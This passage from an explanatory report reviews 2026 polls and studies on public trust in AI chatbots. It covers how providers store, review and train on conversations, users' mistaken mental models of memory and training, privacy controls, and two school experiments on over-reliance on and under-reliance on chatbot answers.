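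This pattern offers some hope that learning can replace general suspicion with more specific criticism. But believing that AI has a positive impact is not the same as trusting a chatbot's answers, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether participants became better at judging them. Only about 9% of the people pollsters first interviewed took part, and all of them had expressed interest in the forum. The figures above also show only changes among participants, without comparing them with the control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys but did not join the discussions. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points, so some may have changed their minds because they tried one.

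Neither the forum nor the news experiment set out to correct a particular false belief. A trial that did would test more directly whether correcting ignorance reduces distrust. Researchers would need to pick a fear that the facts clearly contradict, correct it for a random half of participants, and check whether they became more willing to use AI where it works well. They would also need to check for the opposite effect, since Estonian pupils rejected more correct answers after a lesson on how chatbots work.

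### Rising familiarity and low trust in the 2026 polls

Americans have become more familiar with AI in the past few years without becoming much more trusting. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on an annual survey run with Bentley University, found that the share of adults who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. But between 2025 and 2026, the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Opinion worsened most among adults under 30. The share of them with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%.

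Use of AI has also grown without much change in trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time hardly changed, at 21%.

These trends don't show that learning about AI makes people distrust it. The polls measure how much people think they know, which is a poor measure of what they actually know. Even if knowledge rose and trust fell across a country, the people who learned more may not be the ones who lost trust. Much else also changed over the period, including the models, the news about them and people's fears for their jobs.

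The apparent trend also depends on the starting year. In Gallup's survey, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, almost the same as in 2026, and trust in businesses' use of AI was lower in 2023 and 2024 than it is now. Opinion can also shift faster than people could plausibly learn about AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

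Quinnipiac's March poll is more informative when its answers are split by how much people said they knew about AI:

| | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 25% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Trust it hardly ever | 25% | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Say the people leading AI development do not represent their interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |
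| Say they don't know enough to judge this | 27% | 36% | 50% | 69% |

People who said they knew hardly anything about AI were the most distrustful of its information, as the ignorance explanation predicts. But they were the least likely to be very concerned about AI or to say that its leaders do not represent them. The latter is mainly because so many of them had no opinion about the leaders. Among people with an opinion, 97% of those who said they knew hardly anything felt unrepresented, compared with 88% of those who said they knew a great deal.

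### Distrust of answers, companies and social effects

These results are easier to understand if we separate distrust of AI's answers from distrust of the companies behind it and of its effects on society. According to Gallup, Americans have become less likely since 2023 to say that AI does worse than people at driving, financial advice and medical advice, but most still have little or no trust in the businesses that use it. In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a follow-up to the March poll. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

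Public discussion is similarly mixed. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) studied 230,576 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. Crowd workers labelled a sample, and AI models classified the rest.

 

Pessianzadeh and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of distrust. Three concern what the system produces (unreliability, incompetence, and deception, which includes hallucination), and three concern conduct or motives (opaqueness about data, dishonesty, and malevolence). The seventh, unfamiliarity, is doubt about something new, and it is the kind that ignorance most obviously explains. People most often cited their own experience of using AI as their reason for trusting or distrusting it. One user complained that GPT-4 had stopped following simple instructions. The posts they studied come from forums devoted largely to AI, so they reflect the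 views of unusually interested people.

Learning how a model works mainly helps with distrust of its answers. It does not reveal whether the company stores conversations or lets staff read them. Some users' fears about this are mistaken, but correcting those fears requires facts about how the provider handles data.

Learning about AI also doesn't settle how it will affect society. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. A programmer who understands language models well may expect the same, and knowing more about what they can do could make her more worried.

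People might still want a human involved even if AI were proven accurate. In March, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only a human. Wanting both is not necessarily unwarranted distrust, since a doctor may catch mistakes the AI misses and can be held responsible for the decision.

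## What users believe happens to their conversations

A chatbot's provider makes business and legal decisions about what to do with users' messages, and it can change those decisions without changing the model. To judge whether people trust or distrust chatbots too much with their data, we first need to know what the largest providers say they do with users' messages.

### The path of one message

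Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has started taking an antidepressant and can't sleep, and asks whether to tell his manager. The app sends this to the provider's servers, where the model produces the answer. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain that most popular chatbots work this way because they need a lot of computing power and providers want to moderate what people write.

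The provider then saves the conversation to Daniel's account. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google deletes saved Gemini conversations after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in June 2026.

If memory is on, the software may also save a short note, such as "takes an antidepressant", and add it to the text that the model reads in later conversations. When Daniel asks for a diet plan a month later, the chatbot may take his medicine into account.

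People may read the conversation too. Google has human reviewers read some Gemini conversations to improve its services and catch misuse. It disconnects conversations from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but still asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* does not mention human review, so ChatGPT users have to look elsewhere to learn about it.

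Finally, the provider may use the conversation for training. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model that everyone uses, while a memory note only adds text to Daniel's own conversations. Models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data, so a detail from one person's conversation could later appear in an answer to someone else.

OpenAI trains its models on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts by default, but users can turn this off without losing their chat history. Anthropic (2025) required users of its chatbot, Claude, to choose whether to allow training, and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide. Google trains on Gemini conversations while the Keep Activity setting is on.

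| | ChatGPT (November 2026) | Claude (July 2026) | Gemini (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | If the user allows it | While Keep Activity is on |
| After the user deletes a conversation | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Anthropic deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Google keeps any copy that reviewers have read for up to three years |
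| Temporary or "incognito" conversations | No training; OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days | No training | No training without feedback; Google keeps them for 72 hours |

Deleting a conversation cannot remove it from a model that has already learned from it, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* acknowledges. If the user allows training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified data for up to five years. It may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as breaking its rules. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safety models even if the user has refused training, according to the December 2025 version of its *Is my data used for model training?* ChatGPT users who have opted out can easily miss that giving an answer a thumbs-up may still hand over the whole conversation for training.

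Knowledge of these rules goes out of date quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* stated that temporary chats do not use memories. By November, OpenAI let users start temporary chats that draw on existing memories. The rules also depend on the account. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT Business or Enterprise conversations by default, so an employee who asks the same question at work and at home could have different reasons for caution.

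### Five mental models from 2023

Few users understand in detail what happens to their conversations. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in July and August 2023, 18 of whom used ChatGPT. Participants brought at least three of their own conversations and drew diagrams of how they thought the chatbot answered them and how the company used their messages to improve it. The researchers found three mental models of how the chatbot produces answers and two of how the company improves it.

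| Mental model | People | What they believed | What the belief can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 4 | A message goes in and an answer comes out, with little idea of the steps between | Every point at which someone could store, read or reuse the message |
| Super searcher | 8 | The chatbot looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines the results | The model may have learned from other people's conversations |
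| Stochastic parrot | 6 | A trained model generates the answer word by word, partly by chance | Storage and human review, which happen outside the model |
| Input as quality indicator | 8 | The company uses messages to judge which answers people liked | A later model may repeat details from the message |
| Input as training data | 10 | The company trains on messages, so they can affect later answers | Other people may use the same model, if the user imagines a personal one |

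Zhang and colleagues linked a missed risk most directly to the quality-indicator model. One woman who held this view could not see how a zip code in her message could affect anyone's future answer. Developers do train models on people's ratings, as she believed, but they can also train on the text of the conversation. The hidden risks in the first three rows are inferences from what people believed.

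The "magic" group recalls the sense of wonder that Tully and colleagues measured, but the problem here is practical, because a person who imagines no steps between question and answer has no reason to ask what happens in between. The "super searcher" model has become more accurate since 2023, because many chatbots now search the web. But someone who thinks a chatbot only searches may overlook what it learned in training.

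Knowing how the model works did not reliably help people see the privacy risk. All six people who thought of ChatGPT as a stochastic parrot, the most accurate of the three mental models, had technical backgrounds. Only two of them raised the risk of memorisation before the interviewers did, and one of the six thought messages served only as a quality indicator. The only other person to do so had no technical background and thought of ChatGPT as a searcher. She hesitated to ask it to review her short stories because she feared it would reuse them in other people's answers.

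A lesson on word prediction may leave out what people need to know about their data. Of the 19 people interviewed, 14 did not know that they could opt out of training. A paying subscriber was surprised to learn that OpenAI trained on his conversations by default, which it still does for personal Plus accounts. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common each belief is, especially since the researchers recruited some participants through their own social networks.

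### Mistaking memory for training

Memory has since become a standard feature, and some users misunderstand how it works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought memory worked in ChatGPT. Some believed it lasted for only one conversation. Others thought the company added their past conversations to the model's training data. A third group, closer to the truth, described software that picks out or summarises points to remember. Several admitted they didn't know, including one who worked on AI research but had never used the feature.

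People who believe that closing the window wipes a chatbot's memory can trust it too much. They may mention an illness once and be surprised when it comes up later. The chatbot can also save such details without being asked. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. ChatGPT had saved over 95% of the memory entries without an explicit request from the user.

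Zaman and Hoque reached that figure by searching the message before each new memory for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They counted a memory as automatic if they found no such phrase, so they will have missed requests in other words or languages. Such requests would have to be very common to change the overall finding. But users may not object to a memory they didn't request. Some may have left memory on because they wanted the chatbot to learn about them.

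The audit also found personal health information in 21% of conversations. This category included diet, exercise and sleep habits as well as symptoms and diagnoses, so the share that revealed medical secrets may be smaller. The participants were willing to donate their full histories, and may have been less guarded than other users.

The second mistake, confusing memory with training, makes people distrust the wrong feature. If Daniel turns off memory because he thinks his notes reach other users, he loses the convenience and gains no protection from training, which has a separate setting. His fear has some basis, because on a personal ChatGPT account with the default settings, OpenAI may train on the same conversation that produced the memory. A teacher who told him only that memories are private would leave that risk in place.

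### When trust in a company carries over to its chatbot

People who can't see where their data goes may judge the chatbot by the company behind it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 Americans to try to book a hotel with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia. Participants entered invented personal details and then drew where they thought the information went.

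For Gemini, the drawings fell into four groups:

- Four people saw Gemini as the key player, separate from Google, and did not extend their trust in Google to it.
- Four saw it as a medium that passed information to Google, and their trust in Google did carry over.
- Four saw Gemini and Google as the same thing, so they trusted or distrusted both.
- Nine saw it as an agent that dealt directly with the hotel service, and left Google as a company out of the picture.

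Trust in a company carried over to its AI in only two of the four groups, and distrust could carry over too. One participant felt comfortable with Gemini because she was used to Google, while another refused to give it payment details because of Google's history of privacy problems. Either reaction could be reasonable as a first guess, but users can't learn from a company's reputation how long it keeps a particular chat.

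All 21 drew the agent model for ChatGPT. They pictured their details going from ChatGPT to Expedia and left out OpenAI, which runs the chatbot and stores the conversations. Only five had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, compared with 20 about Gemini. Wang and colleagues suggest that the familiar Expedia logo made the path seem clearer, and that this simpler mental model led to greater trust.

The study's own results make this explanation doubtful. Eight of the nine people who drew the agent model for Gemini were still worried about it, so leaving out the parent company didn't make people relaxed, at least when that company was Google. The tasks also differed, since ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's website to finish the booking while Gemini appeared to complete it. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need privacy notices because it hadn't asked them for sensitive information. Participants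 may have been reacting as much to what each chatbot asked for as to how they imagined the data moving.

A larger survey casts some doubt on how much the recipient matters. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each rate the acceptability of 30 randomly varied scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing identifying details affected the ratings. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a government agency or a big technology company had no detectable effect. People may care about a company's name when they decide whether to type something, but care more about procedures such as consent when they imagine the company sharing it.

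### Unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust

Many of these errors make people too trusting, such as believing that a disclosure lasts for only one session or that OpenAI plays no part in a ChatGPT booking. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which many users also believed that rules such as HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, protected their conversations with chatbots. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, health insurers and firms that handle data for them, so most consumer chatbots fall outside it. When Daniel mentions his antidepressant, his doctor has legal duties under HIPAA, but a chatbot company usually does not.

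The clearest example of unwarranted distrust is the belief that every memory reaches other users. Another comes from one of Wang and colleagues' participants, who assumed that Google used what people told Gemini to sell them things. Google now states that it does not use Gemini conversations to show ads, although it may use data from purchases made through Gemini for advertising, depending on the user's settings. Someone who avoids Gemini only because they expect ads based on their conversations is therefore relying on a belief that contradicts Google's current policy.

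Trust can also become less warranted when a company changes its business. In the 2023 interviews, four people trusted OpenAI more because they did not think it would sell their data or use it for marketing. OpenAI now shows ads in some versions of ChatGPT, with separate controls for personalising them. Showing ads doesn't mean OpenAI sells conversations, but anyone who formed a view of the company in 2023 has reason to revisit that view.

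These examples compare users' beliefs with what companies say. It is harder to judge whether a user is right to doubt that a company follows its policy, because outsiders can rarely check. The doubt is unwarranted only if the company keeps its promises, and a lesson that repeats the privacy policy cannot show that it does.

### Why deletion reassures people more than a training opt-out

Providers offer security and privacy controls partly so that users don't have to rely on trust alone. Kwesi and colleagues searched Apple's App Store in August and September 2025, examined 87 chatbot apps, and found nine kinds of these controls available to non-paying users. They then surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month.

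Each participant imagined using a new chatbot for support with anxiety, depression or a difficult relationship. They considered four of the nine controls, one at a time, and rated how each would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they felt and how helpful they expected it to be. The problem they imagined discussing made no significant difference.

The table gives odds ratios, which compare each control with the option to delete a conversation. A figure of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion. An asterisk marks controls whose ratings did not differ significantly from those for deletion.

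| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete account and data | 1.07* | 1.11* | 0.74* |
| Anonymous chat (not saved to history) | 0.71* | 0.62 | 0.81* |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Keep conversations private or share them | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93* |
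| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | 1.05* | 0.57 |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Process messages on the device only | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Deletion ranked at or near the top on all three questions, while training opt-outs and local processing did poorly. The odds ratios don't show that the weaker controls made people less willing to use a chatbot, though Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write as if they do. A training opt-out would have an odds ratio well below 1 even if everyone said it slightly increased their willingness, as long as they also said deletion strongly increased it.

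The researchers attributed the weak results mainly to poor understanding. Local processing means the model runs on the user's device, so messages don't have to go to the provider's servers. One participant thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another thought it was a way to make the chatbot faster. Some were also unsure whether the training opt-out concerned training only their own chatbot or everyone's, a confusion also found in the 2023 interviews.

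But confusion probably explains only part of the difference. Roughly one in five people who rated local processing expressed confusion about it (33 of about 157, assuming the researchers spread the controls evenly), although others may have been confused without saying so. Some who understood it reasonably objected that a model small enough to run on a phone might be less capable. Similarly, 24 people understood the training opt-out, but it drew their attention to the idea that a company would otherwise profit from their distress, which they resented.

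Participants worried that a partner, relative or friend would pick up their phone and read their conversations, which may also explain why people prefer deletion. Deleting a conversation protects well against this, and an extra identity check can keep the same person out of the account. Neither stops the provider from training on a conversation before it is deleted. A training opt-out offers better protection against that, but it was the control that made people feel least protected. Someone who worries about training but relies on deletion may therefore feel safer than they are.

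About a third of participants (34%) doubted that controls would work as promised, and 17% thought no control could give meaningful protection. Such doubts are too broad, since turning off training or using a temporary chat does change what providers say they do. But doubts about deletion have some basis. In 2025, a court order in a case involving The New York Times required OpenAI to keep deleted and temporary conversations. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, the order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and only a small number of legal and security staff could see the data. Even without that order, OpenAI keeps deleted conversations for more than 30 days when the law or security requires it.

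Reassurance can also lead people to reveal more. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, 116 people (33%) said that privacy controls would help them open up, and 40 people wanted to be more honest but doubted that the controls would protect them. More disclosure is good if it leads to better help and the controls really protect users. If a control does less than users think, it creates unwarranted trust. The survey can't show which would happen, because participants rated imaginary chatbots and disclosed nothing to them.

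Kwesi and colleagues recommend describing controls by their results, for example by replacing "local-only processing" with "Your conversations never leave your device". The new wording seems likely to help people who don't know what "local" means, but the survey did not test it. A short label may also hide exceptions. "We won't train on your chats" would be easy to understand, but wrong for a user who later gives feedback on an answer.

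### Why people disclose despite knowing the risks

Better explanations may not change what people type. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% of ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal matters.

Researchers often call this a gap between concern and behaviour. The first two figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents both considered the conversations sensitive and discussed health. But people can discuss health without revealing a secret, for example by asking how much protein is in lentils or describing a symptom without giving a name. The survey recorded topics, so it shows that worried people use chatbots for sensitive subjects, but not how much they reveal.

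People may also share personal information because they think the help is worth the risk. In the 2023 interviews, one woman shared her work history because ChatGPT could not improve her CV without it. Nine of the 19 interviewees felt that sharing a little more hardly mattered because so much of their information was already available elsewhere. This resignation could come from knowing a lot about data collection, so teaching people about more risks might make it worse.

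Fifteen of the 19 participants sometimes tried to protect their privacy by editing what they shared, leaving out details or asking only general questions. One gave ChatGPT the name of a different college, and another removed personal information from emails before asking it to revise them. But one participant shared research files containing other people's full names and experiences, although she disliked the idea of anyone doing the same with hers.

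Withholding information can also make a chatbot less helpful. One man wanted financial advice but never felt comfortable entering his income or family details. He kept his questions general, found the answers less useful and gave up. He didn't know that he could opt out of having his conversations used for training. If training was his main worry, opting out might have let him get better advice, but it would not have helped if he feared that OpenAI would store his financial details at all.

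The interviewers explained to participants that models can memorise training data. Of the 16 people who had not already raised this risk, four were surprised and became more concerned, and three of those said they might change what they shared. Most of the others were not worried. Some said they had shared nothing sensitive, and others found the risk too abstract to imagine. The researchers recorded only what people said they might do, and they had no comparison group that did not hear the explanation.

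In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed what ten computer science students typed into a copy of ChatGPT during tasks such as writing emails and summarising documents. The students did not know that the study was about privacy. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send details such as names, phone numbers or addresses. They could use the panel to remove the details, replace them with false ones or make them more general, and it included shortcuts to the memory and training settings.

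Students paid little attention to privacy in the first session. With the panel, they protected more information, sometimes by editing messages themselves. This suggests people who ignore a risk while concentrating on a task may act on it when reminded. However, everyone used the panel second, so practice or guesses about the study's purpose could have contributed. The personal details came from the tasks rather than the students' own lives. Nezhad and colleagues also combined a warning with easy ways to act on it, so the study can't show whether knowledge alone would have been enough.

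These studies offer no direct evidence that learning about data flows makes people disclose more wisely, because none taught a randomly chosen group how their data flows and then measured what they disclosed. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in design. It randomly assigned 502 people and measured disclosure, but varied the chatbot's behaviour instead of what participants knew.

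A trial could test this by giving people tasks on two accounts, one that allows training and one that does not. Some personal details would be needed for a useful answer, and others would be irrelevant. If the lesson only made people suspicious, they would hold back all these details on both accounts and get worse answers. If it helped them judge the risk, they would leave out irrelevant details on both, be more guarded on the account that allows training, and still share the necessary details on the other.

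## Two school lessons on how chatbots work

Researchers have more directly tested lessons on how chatbots produce answers than lessons on data flows. Two teams taught some pupils and not others, then observed both groups using a chatbot. In Estonia, pupils who read a short text about how ChatGPT works and fails rejected more of its correct answers. In France, pupils who attended a two-hour workshop asked more follow-up questions and wrote slightly better answers.

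### What the pupils learned and did

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a text about ChatGPT on 36 Estonians in their final year of school in October 2024. All of them read an introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths. A randomly chosen group of 19 also read the rest of the text, while the other 17 read only the introduction. The rest of the text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts (the messages a user types) and showed screenshots of mistakes, including one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction alone, so the lesson took about three and a half minutes.

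All the pupils then did eight maths puzzles meant for younger children. A screenshot below each puzzle showed an answer from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Puppart and Aru had chosen four puzzles that GPT-4o got right and four that it got wrong. Pupils could use its answer or reject it and pick from four others.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran the French study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, with 116 pupils at one school. Their workshop covered how a model generates text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, but it also included practice in small groups. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot and judged the reply. If the reply was poor, they revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

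Two days later, the 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. None of the problems had come up in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of these prompts were "underspecified" (they left out details the chatbot needed), but the pupils did not know this. The problems were on paper, so pupils could not paste them into the chatbot, and they had to write their final answers in their own words.

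| | Estonia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 36, aged 18–19 | 116, aged 13–15 |
| Lesson | A text that took about 3.4 minutes to read | A two-hour workshop with practice |
| Who received it | Individuals, chosen at random | Whole classes, chosen by timetable |
| Test | Eight puzzles, straight afterwards | Six science problems, two days later |
| What pupils accepted or rejected | ChatGPT's answers | Suggested prompts |

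### More right answers rejected in Estonia

| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% (38 of 68) | 48.7% (37 of 76) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% (13 of 68) | 36.8% (28 of 76) |
| Sound decisions (right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected) | 62.5% (85 of 136) | 57.2% (87 of 152) |

The difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the difference in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = .025). Pupils who read the full text were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 14.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points in the other group. They also accepted less advice overall, 56% against 68%. Although that was closer to the advice's true accuracy of 50%, they made worse decisions because most of the extra answers they rejected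 were right.

These estimates are very imprecise because the study had so few pupils. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance of between a fall of 27 percentage points and a rise of 13. For under-reliance, the interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 33. Puppart and Aru suggest that any effect on over-reliance is probably not large, but a study this small can't rule out a large one. A trial would need roughly 500 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 7 points.

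Puppart and Aru consider whether the text led pupils to reject right answers because seeing ChatGPT's mistakes made them distrust its answers in general. They doubt this because general distrust should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance was lower among pupils who read the full text, and the true reduction could have been much larger than the one observed, so general distrust remains a plausible explanation.

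The text also warned pupils that ChatGPT can fail at simple maths and logic, which the puzzles involved, and that its mistakes are unpredictable. Its advice included asking the same question several times in different words, but pupils saw only a screenshot, so they could not try this. They had new reasons to doubt all eight answers but little new help in working out which four were wrong.

Pupils could easily have caught some of the mistakes by checking the working, without knowing anything about AI. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT calculated that one weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its answer. In another, it gave someone's age as 6 when the only ages allowed were 3, 8, 12 and 14, and 21 pupils accepted that. Knowing about word prediction would have helped in either case only by prompting pupils to check.

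Taking longer did not clearly help either. Pupils who spent more time on puzzles with wrong advice accepted less of it, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes partly from fast thinking. But pupils who spent more time on puzzles with right advice also accepted less of it, so slower pupils may just have been more inclined to reject whatever ChatGPT suggested.

Two features of the study may have exaggerated the rise in under-reliance. When a pupil rejected ChatGPT's answer, Puppart and Aru removed it from the remaining options, to stop pupils from clicking "no" automatically. A pupil who clicked "no" to solve the puzzle herself would therefore count as under-reliant even if she reached the same answer as ChatGPT, because she could no longer select it. The full text also encouraged pupils to check answers, so some of its apparent harm may have come from pupils who clicked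 "no" to check ChatGPT's answer and then could not choose it.

Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the full text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from only one group. If careful pupils take longer, and pupils who take longer reject more, the exclusions could account for part of the difference.

### What general suspicion costs as chatbots improve

The researchers chose the puzzles so that the chatbot would give the Estonian pupils wrong advice half the time. A more accurate chatbot would change how much the pupils' suspicion hurt them. The table shows the results for different levels of accuracy, assuming the pupils would still accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. The study didn't test this assumption because it used only one level of accuracy.

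Pupils make a sound decision when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Those who read only the introduction accepted 80.9% of right answers and rejected 44.1% of wrong ones, so with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, (0.9 × 80.9%) + (0.1 × 44.1%) = 77.2% of their decisions would be sound. Those who read the full text accepted 63.2% of right answers and rejected 51.3% of wrong ones, so the figure for them would be (0.9 × 63.2%) + (0.1 × 51.3%) = 62.0%.

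| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Sound decisions, introduction only | Sound decisions, full text | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 77.2% | 62.0% | 15.2 |
| 99% | 80.5% | 63.0% | 17.5 |

The loss grows as the chatbot improves because suspicious users have fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to reject. Out of 100 answers from a chatbot that is right half the time, readers of the full text would reject about nine more right answers than the other group and accept about four fewer wrong ones. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, they would reject about 16 more right answers, and the number of wrong answers they accept would fall by less than one. At these rates, the full text would improve decisions only if the chatbot were right less than about 29% of the time.

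This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. When half the advice is right, the text is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 2.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. When 90% is right, accepting a wrong answer has to be about 22 times as bad. The difference might be that large for a dangerous instruction about rewiring a house, but it seems unlikely for a maths puzzle.

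The assumption of fixed rates could be wrong in either direction. People who notice that a chatbot is usually right may become less suspicious, which would reduce the loss. A better chatbot's few remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so people would catch fewer of them with or without a lesson. Outside the experiment, someone who rejects a right answer can often find it elsewhere and lose only time. Still, a current chatbot would probably solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the first for this kind of task.

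### More follow-up questions in France

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Workshop pupils accepted underspecified prompts less often than control pupils did, and well-specified prompts about as often. The gap between the acceptance rates for the two kinds of prompt was 22.9 percentage points in the workshop group and 12.5 in the control group. Workshop pupils therefore seemed better at telling the prompts apart, the opposite of the Estonian result, but the gain was not statistically significant when Clerc and colleagues tested it directly (p = .150).

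The workshop had a much clearer effect on follow-up questions. Workshop pupils who had accepted a poor prompt were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. Their judgements of its answers also matched the quality of the prompts more closely, and they rated answers to well-specified prompts as correct more often than answers to underspecified ones. Clerc and colleagues had checked that the underspecified prompts produced worse answers. However, this comparison covers only the prompts that pupils accepted, and the workshop had changed which prompts they accepted.

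When pupils in the control group replaced a well-specified prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4.3 points lower than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. Workshop pupils who asked more follow-up questions after underspecified prompts scored about 5 points higher out of 20, but the control group showed no such link. The workshop may have taught pupils what to ask as well as when, although abler pupils may both ask more questions and write better answers.

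Pupils' trust ratings did not change significantly after the workshop, even though their behaviour differed from that of the control group. If the researchers had measured only trust, the workshop would have seemed to have no effect. Clerc and colleagues compared ratings before and after the workshop only among pupils who attended it, so they could not tell whether other pupils' trust changed over the same period. They also adapted the questionnaire from earlier work without validating it for this age group.

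The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a sample of 116 pupils might suggest. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable and did not measure science ability beforehand, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. The analysis also treated each pupil as an independent case, although classmates share teachers and habits. This tends to make chance differences look more convincing than they are, which matters most for the modest difference in final scores (p = .040).

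Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of scheduling problems at the end of the school year. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations and relied on pupils to record whether they had asked a follow-up question. Pupils who had just learned that follow-up questions are a good idea may have been more likely to report asking one.

### Why the results may differ

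The French workshop was about 35 times as long as the Estonian lesson, but length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because short texts reduced over-reliance in two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru describe. In *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), people accepted fewer of an AI's wrong answers after being warned that it performs worse on data unlike its training data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

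Both experiments used simulated AI systems rather than chatbots. A chatbot's confident reasoning may make its wrong answers harder to resist. Chiang and Yin's warning also identified when people should be careful, whereas the Estonian text described mistakes as unpredictable. A lesson that identifies the risky cases gives people a reason to keep accepting advice in other cases.

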